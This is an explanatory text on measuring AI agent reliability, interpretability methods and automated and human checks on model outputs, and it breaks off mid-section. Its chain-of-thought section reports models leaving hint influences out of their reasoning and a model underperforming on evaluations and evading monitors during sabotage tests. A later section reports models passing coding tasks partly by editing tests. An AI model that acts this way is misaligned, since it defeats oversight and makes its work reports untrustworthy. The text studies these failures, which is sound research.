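In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in AI agents, systems in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser or a database to work through a task. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs and five rewordings of each task.

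Their measure of run-to-run consistency is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. An agent that completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time has a consistency of 1. One that completes every task in four runs out of five has the same accuracy, 80%, but a consistency of 0.36. People can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they can't do that with the second. Five runs make the measure somewhat generous, since an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0.

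Consistency was low for every model, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Where possible, Rabanser and colleagues switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next word, but the outcomes still varied. Tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are can cause this. The deliberate randomness can't be switched off in models that reason at length before answering, so it may explain some of their variation.

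The results for reworded tasks were more encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues divided each model's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. The latest models generally had modestly higher ratios than older ones, although many models remained sensitive to wording. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed at random or data arrived in a different format.

Overall reliability, which also includes how well agents predict their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The study used one agent design per benchmark, and another design might have given different results. Faulty test questions are a less likely explanation for the inconsistency. The customer-service benchmark had errors in 24 of its original 50 tasks. Leaving those tasks out raised every model's accuracy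 but did not reliably raise consistency.

A buyer who runs an agent five times on each task may discover that it is unreliable, but five successes don't show that it is reliable. An agent with a 55% chance of completing a task will still succeed five times in a row about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time on a task, the buyer needs 59 successes in a row.

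## Looking inside a model and testing the explanations

Repeated runs can show that an agent is unreliable but not why it fails. To find out why, people choose a model they can read, calculate an explanation for a single output, study the network's internal workings or read the reasoning a language model writes. These explanations can be wrong, so each kind needs its own test.

### Three causes of opacity

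*How the machine thinks* lists three causes of opacity: secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the scale of the model. The remedy depends on the cause. Disclosure removes secrecy, and an expert can make up for a lack of training, but neither makes a network with millions of weights readable.

US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again, but the company keeps the model secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) suggests, based on the model's documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it.

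A good cross-validation score doesn't reduce any kind of opacity, because calculating it requires only the model's outputs and the right answers. For example, the accuracy of the 100 pronoun models didn't show how much each one relied on occupational stereotypes.

### Readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should use a readable model in the first place instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. Her main example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

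1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm found them by minimising the share of training cases misclassified plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the training error by at least one percentage point. The λ term is a regulariser that penalises long rule lists instead of large weights.

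Models with fewer factors also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 factors contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three factors.

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a model can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different variables. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a second model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

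She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. For data in tables, the evidence largely supports her. In the civil war studies, the large advantage of complex models disappeared once the leakage was corrected. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, cite work in which additive models achieved the best known accuracy on many tabular datasets. An additive model adds up one curve per feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features, so people can plot every part of it. But on pictures of birds, Enouen and Liu found a large gap between additive models and neural networks. Rudin's claim about image models is weaker than her claim about tables: she thinks some forms of readability are possible without losing accuracy.

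Another objection is that a simple model can still be bad. The first Epic sepsis model was a logistic regression, and it missed two thirds of the cases at Michigan. Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies can earn more from secret ones. She also describes a network that relied on the word "portable", which indicates the type of equipment on some X-rays, and says a readable model would have exposed this. However, researchers found that shortcut in an ordinary neural network, so opacity didn't prevent the discovery, though it may have delayed it.

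Rudin proposes requiring sellers of opaque models to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A buyer can ask for this without waiting for a law. If a readable model does about as well on the same held-out data, the buyer gains little by accepting an opaque one.

### Short models with correlated features

Reading a model isn't enough to tell which features matter, because the lasso's choice between correlated features can be arbitrary. A doctor who sees that a lasso model leaves out a blood test may wrongly conclude that the test carries no information.

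*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short proof that a feature ranking can't be faithful, stable and complete all at once if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to another, so it can't be stable. The only way to satisfy both conditions is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

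An analyst should refit a short model on many resamples of the data and count how often each feature appears before treating its features as the important ones. If two correlated features keep replacing each other, the analyst should report them as a group. Even then, the model's arithmetic still correctly describes how that one model works.

### Shapley values

Feature attribution leaves the model unchanged and gives each input feature a share of the credit for one output. The popular method SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let v(S) be the output when the model has the features in a set S, with the others averaged out or set to reference values. With d features in total, which form the set N, the Shapley value of feature j is

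$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big)$$

The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in the model's output when j is added to those already included, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the model's output minus its output with no features.

Two simple alarms illustrate what the average leaves out. One sounds only if a patient has both a fever and a fast pulse, and the other sounds if a patient has either. The patient in this example has both signs, and the reference patient has neither.

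| Signs given to the model | Alarm that needs both | Alarm that needs either |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 1 |
| Fast pulse only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the fever | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 |
| Output if the fever goes away | 0 | 1 |

The fast pulse also gets 0.5 in each case. A nurse who sees these values can't tell whether bringing down the fever would stop the alarm. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) explains that, in general, each of two features gets its own unique contribution, plus half of what the two achieve only together and half of what either could achieve alone. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar result for two identical models that share credit. Each gets 0.5, although either could be removed without loss.

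Shapley values also depend on how the analyst fills in the missing features. For example, a model might output feature a and ignore feature b, in data where b always equals a and both average zero. If the analyst averages a over all the data, a case where both are 1 gives a value of 1 to a and 0 to b. These values describe the model's arithmetic correctly, but computing them involves running the model on combinations that never occur, such as a = 1 and b = 0. Averaging a only over cases with the same b instead gives each feature 0.5, even though the model never uses b. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and recommends reporting those assumptions with every ranking.

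### Randomisation tests for heat maps

For pictures, attributions usually take the form of a heat map, called a saliency map, that highlights the pixels with the most influence. A map that highlights a bird may do so only because birds have sharp outlines, even if the map looks convincing.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of the training data, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in both tests.

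Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed the test because they changed when the model's weights were made random. GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, also passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative parts of the gradient on the way back through the network, hardly changed, whether or not it was combined with GradCAM. Both kinds of map looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

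Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one. People could still make out the bird in its maps after several layers had become random, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture itself, which keeps the outline visible whatever the network has learned. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps' pixel values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

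*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the pictures used. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label, so a good map should highlight that object. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on these pictures, so the original failures don't prove that guided backpropagation is useless everywhere.

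Passing the randomisation tests is also weak evidence for a method. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because different weights would give different noise. Rudin gives an example in which the heat map for the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Before relying on heat maps, an engineer should compare the maps for several labels, and train a copy of the network on pictures with a planted shortcut, such as a coloured tag, to check that the maps highlight it.

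### What an attribution implies about changing an input

A positive attribution to income means that a person's income raises their score relative to the average. People often read it as advice to earn more, but it carries no information about how the score would change if the person's income rose. Suppose a model uses only income, and the score rises from zero by one point for every $1,000 up to $60,000, then falls at the same rate to zero at $120,000. If incomes are spread evenly over that range, the average score is 30. Someone who earns $70,000 has a score of 50, so income gets an attribution of +20, but earning more would lower the score.

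Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalised this problem. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the output minus its average over reference data, and linear, meaning that each feature in an additive model gets the credit for its own part. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. Someone uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the case, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature. If the model could be any of a rich class, as neural networks are, every such decision rule satisfies

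$$\text{sensitivity}\le 1-\text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and 1 − specificity is the chance of a false alarm, each measured on the model in the class for which it is worst. Tossing a coin does as well. The proof uses two models that behave in opposite ways near the case being explained but get the same attribution because they also differ further away.

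A worst-case result might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on small neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

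Enouen and Liu reply that the failures have a common cause. They prove that SHAP can be used to answer every question about a class of models correctly only if those models have no interactions between features. An analyst can therefore train an additive model on the same data, and if it is as accurate as the opaque one, SHAP can generally be trusted there. But a single attribution can still mislead without interactions, as it does for the income model, which has only one feature. Their result applies when an analyst can plot a feature's attribution across all its values, which recovers the whole curve. If the additive model is as accurate, the analyst could also use it in place of the opaque one, as Rudin would advise.

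As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs changed to test it. In their example, the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect over 90% of the time for one feature. Ten features that may change together take about 20,000 trials, so the approach works best for narrow questions.

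### Explanations that state where they hold

Direct trials answer one question about one case, but an applicant refused a loan usually wants advice that will remain true for a while. Banks can offer a counterfactual explanation, which is a similar case that the model would have approved. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank who is told to raise her balance to $14,000, which takes her two years. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. With a complicated model, both assumptions can be false even though the explanation was correct when she received it.

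In an earlier paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) explain why such an explanation can be nearly worthless by itself. They compare the models that fit the output with those that fit both the output and the explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the second set has a lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. Shapley values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Counterfactuals become informative if the model's output can't change too abruptly.

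The provider therefore has to vouch for a region around the case, and Günther and colleagues propose doing so on an explanation card. Their example card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 marks. The card also states that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a change of job could alter the decision. An auditor can test a card by generating many cases inside the stated region and checking that the model approves them all. The card can't protect the applicant if the bank replaces the model in the meantime.

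### Sparse autoencoders and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its output. When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single activation rarely has one clear meaning, because the network can represent more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own combination of them.

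A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these combinations. It turns the activations h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z:

$$z=\max(0,\,Wh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c$$

Training chooses W, b, D and c to minimise

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The second term is the lasso's penalty, applied to the entries of z. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts on which it is active. They might name a feature "positive sentiment" if it is active on film reviews full of praise.

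A name of this kind is a guess. One check is whether a few features can predict the sentiment of new reviews. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a careful version of this check for four text-classification tasks. It trains classifiers on 1, 20 or 100 features, chooses the features afresh in every training fold, removes test texts that also occur in the training data, and runs the same classifiers on randomly chosen features. If 20 random features predict sentiment almost as well as the 20 best, the prediction is little evidence that the best features are named correctly.

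The features also have to beat simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on them with ordinary classifiers built directly on the activations, under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. The features did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. This counts against using them to detect known concepts, but they may still help researchers find concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

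Even a perfect prediction shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing a feature while the network is running and observing the output. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a clear success with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and features related to Texas were active as it did so. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step. However, the researchers got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

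Interventions can also mislead. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing only one won't change the answer, so researchers have to remove them together as well as separately. A large change can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Researchers should therefore use the explanation to predict, before the experiment, how the output will change on new prompts, and check that equally large changes to random features don't have the same effect.

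### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it, and it often contains useful clues. But developers train models mainly to reach good answers, and a model can do that without writing down everything that influenced it.

Researchers can measure such omissions by planting something that influences a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic team added hints to multiple-choice questions. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the exact figures are out of date.

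At a rate of 25%, the absence of a mention is almost no evidence that the hint didn't determine the answer. Suppose a hint determines 10% of a model's answers, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. The hint then determined 7.7% of the answers whose reasoning doesn't mention it, which is only slightly less than the 10% for all answers.

Even incomplete reasoning can help catch misbehaviour if it contains enough for a reader or a second model to notice a problem. This property is called monitorability. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" safeguard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it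 for most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. But that improvement is harder to verify when the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning.

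Before relying on a model's written reasoning, a tester should plant influences like those that matter in the intended use and count how often the reasoning reveals them. The tester can also change a step in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If a false intermediate result doesn't affect the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that step. Testers have to repeat both tests for every new version, since Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's.

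## Automated checks on a model's outputs

Automated checks can catch some wrong outputs that even a well-tested model produces in use. They differ in what they require and in which errors they miss.

### How many flags are right

If 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, a check with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 160 wrong outputs and 490 sound ones, so only about 25% of its flags are right. In general, that share is

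$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate.

| Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 5% | 650 | 25% | 40 |
| 200 | 95% | 5% | 680 | 28% | 10 |
| 200 | 80% | 1% | 258 | 62% | 40 |
| 20 | 80% | 5% | 515 | 3% | 4 |

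A higher detection rate lets fewer errors through but hardly changes how often a flag is right. That depends mostly on the false alarm rate and on how common errors are. If the model improves until only 20 outputs are wrong, 97% of the same check's flags will be false alarms.

### Exact tests and rules

Some checks compare an output with a known right answer, or with a condition that every right answer meets. For example, a program can run tests on code that a model has written, check that the lines of an invoice add up to its total, or reject a date of birth in the future. Checking a condition misses errors that still meet it, such as a wrong price on an invoice whose total includes the same mistake.

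*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system in which language models analyse X-ray telescope data and write their own analysis tools. A number may appear in a report only if it appears in the request or in the recorded output of an accepted tool, or if the report gives its location in a cited paper. This rule stops many invented numbers, but a number copied correctly from the output of a faulty tool would pass.

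The tools therefore have their own checks, including a scan for 35 phrases that often accompany made-up values. Zhou tested these checks by planting 65 defects. The scan and two related checks stopped six of the eight fabrications that came with such a phrase and none of the six that came without one. Zhou also planted wrong results, such as an angle with its sign flipped. The checks stopped all four that had a test exposing the error and none of the 15 whose tests missed it. In total, the checks stopped 18 of the 65 defects and rejected none of 69 sound changes.

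### Consistency tests

When nobody knows the right answer, a check can still compare outputs that should be related in a known way. Zhou's system calls for tests of whether a tool's results stay the same when someone splits or combines the input data. A model that totals expenses should give the same total whatever the order of the receipts, and its totals for January and February should add up to its total for both months. But a model that read every dollar amount as pounds would still pass both tests.

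The simplest consistency test is to ask a model the same question twice and flag the answer if the two differ. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly on each run. Its second answer will differ from its first 80% of the time when the first is wrong and 20% of the time when the first is right, so the test has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. But if a model gives the same wrong answers on every run, the test detects none of its errors.

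### Confidence thresholds and calibration

Many models give each output a probability of being right, and a check can flag every output whose probability is below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computing, but choosing the threshold and testing the model's calibration require labelled cases. To test calibration, an analyst groups the cases by probability and compares the average probability in each group with the share of outputs that were right.

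Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful check. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 9,000 outputs 99% confidence and another 1,000 outputs 89% confidence. On average, 90 of the first group and 110 of the second are wrong. Flagging the second group gives a detection rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 9%. A model that gives all 10,000 outputs 98% confidence can also be perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its wrong outputs from its right ones.

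With a calibrated model, users can estimate how many errors to expect above a confidence threshold, but recalibrating a model doesn't normally make the threshold better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Language models also compute the probability of a particular wording, so a true statement with twenty possible phrasings may get a low probability for each one.

### Conformal prediction

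Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

1. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training. For each, calculate how badly the right answer fits, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 10%. Sort the n scores and find the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
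3. For a new case, return every answer whose score is at most q.

With 99 labelled cases and a miss rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For a patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 35% for bronchitis and 10% for neither, the set contains both diseases. A check could flag the case because the set contains more than one answer.

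The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer})\ge 1-\alpha$$

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. Ties can only raise this chance. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one source, but can fail at a new hospital or when the data drift over time. The model doesn't have to be accurate, although a poor one will usually return large sets.

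The 90% is an average over cases and over possible samples of labelled cases. For a single sample of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The rate can also differ greatly between groups of patients. If 7% of patients have sepsis, the sets could omit sepsis for all of them and still contain the right answer for the other 93%.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to the outputs that pass the check. Suppose it permits 1,000 misses in 10,000 sets, and 3,000 of those sets contain several answers and always include the right one. All 1,000 misses could then fall among the other 7,000 sets, which contain a single answer and pass the check, making about 14% of the unflagged answers wrong.

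### Shift alarms

A shift alarm compares recent inputs or outputs with those from a reference period, so it works without the correct answers. For example, a model might have raised alerts for 17% of patients during testing and for 23% of 1,000 patients this week. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so the 6-point rise almost certainly reflects a real change. To compare many features at once, an engineer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than guessing on inputs held out from its training, the source of the inputs has changed.

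The alarm applies to a batch of cases and doesn't show which outputs are wrong, or whether any are. A new camera may set it off by altering every picture slightly, without affecting the model's answers. An alarm based on inputs and outputs alone can also miss a real change, as when more borrowers default in a recession although their applications look the same. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. Someone who tests 200 features every day at the 1% level will get about two false alarms a day even if nothing has changed.

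### A second model as judge

A second model can review outputs that can't be checked with an exact rule, such as essays and summaries. It needs instructions and preferably something to check the output against. It may make the same mistakes as the first model.

Zhou's system used a model from a different company to review each new tool that passed the automatic checks. This reviewer rejected 46 of the 47 remaining defects, but also 40 of the 69 sound changes, a false alarm rate of 58%. At those rates, a check on 10,000 outputs with 200 errors would catch about 196 of them but also flag about 5,700 sound outputs. The 58% probably overstates how often the reviewer was wrong, since most of its objections were to real weaknesses in the tests or code. A false rejection also does little harm in Zhou's system, because the model that wrote the tool can revise it and try again, usually up to five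 attempts in total.

Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer. They detected between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 changes that were sound. The three models that detected the most defects also wrongly rejected the most changes, and they sometimes changed their verdicts when given the same submission again.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of AI reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors, some subtle and some blatant, in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They altered citations, numbers, mathematics and general statements. One paper reported cutting a calculation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. They changed the 4 to a 6, which is inconsistent with the 200-fold speed-up claimed in the same sentence.

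The researchers tested twelve reviewing systems. Six were single language models, given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also run programs and download papers. Skepthical, their own system, combines models from three companies with computer algebra, numerical checks in code and retrieval of cited papers. The table gives the share of planted errors that eight of the systems detected.

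| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
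| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

With the same one-sentence prompt, the best and worst models differed by about 50 percentage points in both fields. A buyer therefore learns little from the claim that "an AI reviewer" has checked a document. Two smaller models trained specifically on paper reviews or error detection found fewer than 3% of the errors.

Running code helped when there was something to calculate. In astrophysics, Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors and 71% of the mathematical errors. The same model with the same instructions but no tools found 79% and 55%. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations, the tools made no significant difference. Claude Code also needed the long instructions to use its tools. With only the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts on the astrophysics papers and found fewer errors than the model without tools.

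Retrieving the cited papers raised the detection of citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which always retrieves them, found 47% of the errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53%, slightly fewer than the best systems that don't always retrieve papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models already contained more information about that literature, and more of the planted errors there could be detected from general knowledge of the field.

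Skepthical's overall lead is less certain. GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 76.1% in machine learning papers, results not significantly different from Skepthical's. However, 17% of GPT-5.5's flags on unaltered astrophysics papers were clearly false, compared with 3% of Skepthical's.

Zubeldia and colleagues call this share the false-positive rate. It differs from a false alarm rate, which would require counting the sound statements that the systems did not flag. The share was below 10% for most systems. Mathematical flags were the least reliable, with 30% clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

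Language models also did most of the scoring. When they had a list of the planted errors, they agreed closely on which ones a review had found. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions on one paper and agreed with 127. The scoring models agreed much less about general flags on unaltered papers, where they had no answer key, so the false-positive figures are less certain than the detection rates.

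The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have found more or fewer errors. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Changing one number leaves a contradiction elsewhere in the paper, whereas a scientist who misunderstands a method may repeat the mistake throughout.

An earlier generation of models did much worse on a similar test. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers. Two open-weight models found 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. The models found fewer errors when shown the figures as well as the text, and half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures the models had never seen.

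### Real bugs in code changes

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used bugs that programmers had already found and fixed, rather than planted errors. For each bug, they asked an AI agent to review the code change that introduced it, without telling the agent that a bug existed. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one company's private code.

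On the open-source tasks, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percentage points on the private code. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone.

The agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

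Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. The best agent made about six comments per change, and each change had one known bug. The other comments may have been useful, trivial or wrong. The benchmark includes only bugs that someone eventually found, so it can't measure how well agents detect bugs that everyone misses.

### When the check is wrong

The flagging arithmetic assumes that someone knows which outputs are wrong. Often the only evidence is another automated check, which can also make errors. One example is SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark on which OpenAI found contamination. It has 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software, and a model passes a task if its code passes hidden tests.

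OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

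The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3, one of its earlier models, had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make a task hard to pass, so this selection probably favoured faulty tasks. The audit found about 82 of them, which is 16% of the full benchmark of 500. The true share may be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

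The tests for those other tasks are less likely to be too strict, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could be too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files changed along with the original fix. These may not cover everything a model's code affects, so a solution that breaks something else can pass.

Faulty tests can also reward the wrong ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Zhou cites an experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which the tests contradicted the task description, so a correct solution would fail. The strongest model still passed in 54% of tasks, sometimes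 by editing the tests.

Developers should test a check before relying on it. They can plant errors in outputs to see whether the check is too lenient, and run it on sound outputs that reach the right result in different ways to see whether it is too strict.

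## Human review of a model's outputs

An automated check can only test requirements that someone has written down. A human reviewer may also know what an output is for and what its user needs. Suppose a model drafts a letter telling a patient to take a tablet with breakfast. The drug and dose match the record, so the letter passes every automated check, but a nurse who knows that the patient must fast that morning before an operation would stop it. Similarly, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that software project maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass the automated tests.

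Reviewers need information and time to use this advantage. A nurse who sees only the letter can do little more than the rules do. Even well-informed reviewers miss errors, and researchers have measured several reasons why.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Haste may explain part of this, because people in a later experiment caught mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

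Radiologists also seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. A test session differs from a working day in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

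Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other things. To model the effect of such a shift, suppose a reviewer scores each output by how suspicious it seems. Scores average 0 for sound outputs and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the reviewer flags everything above a cut-off.

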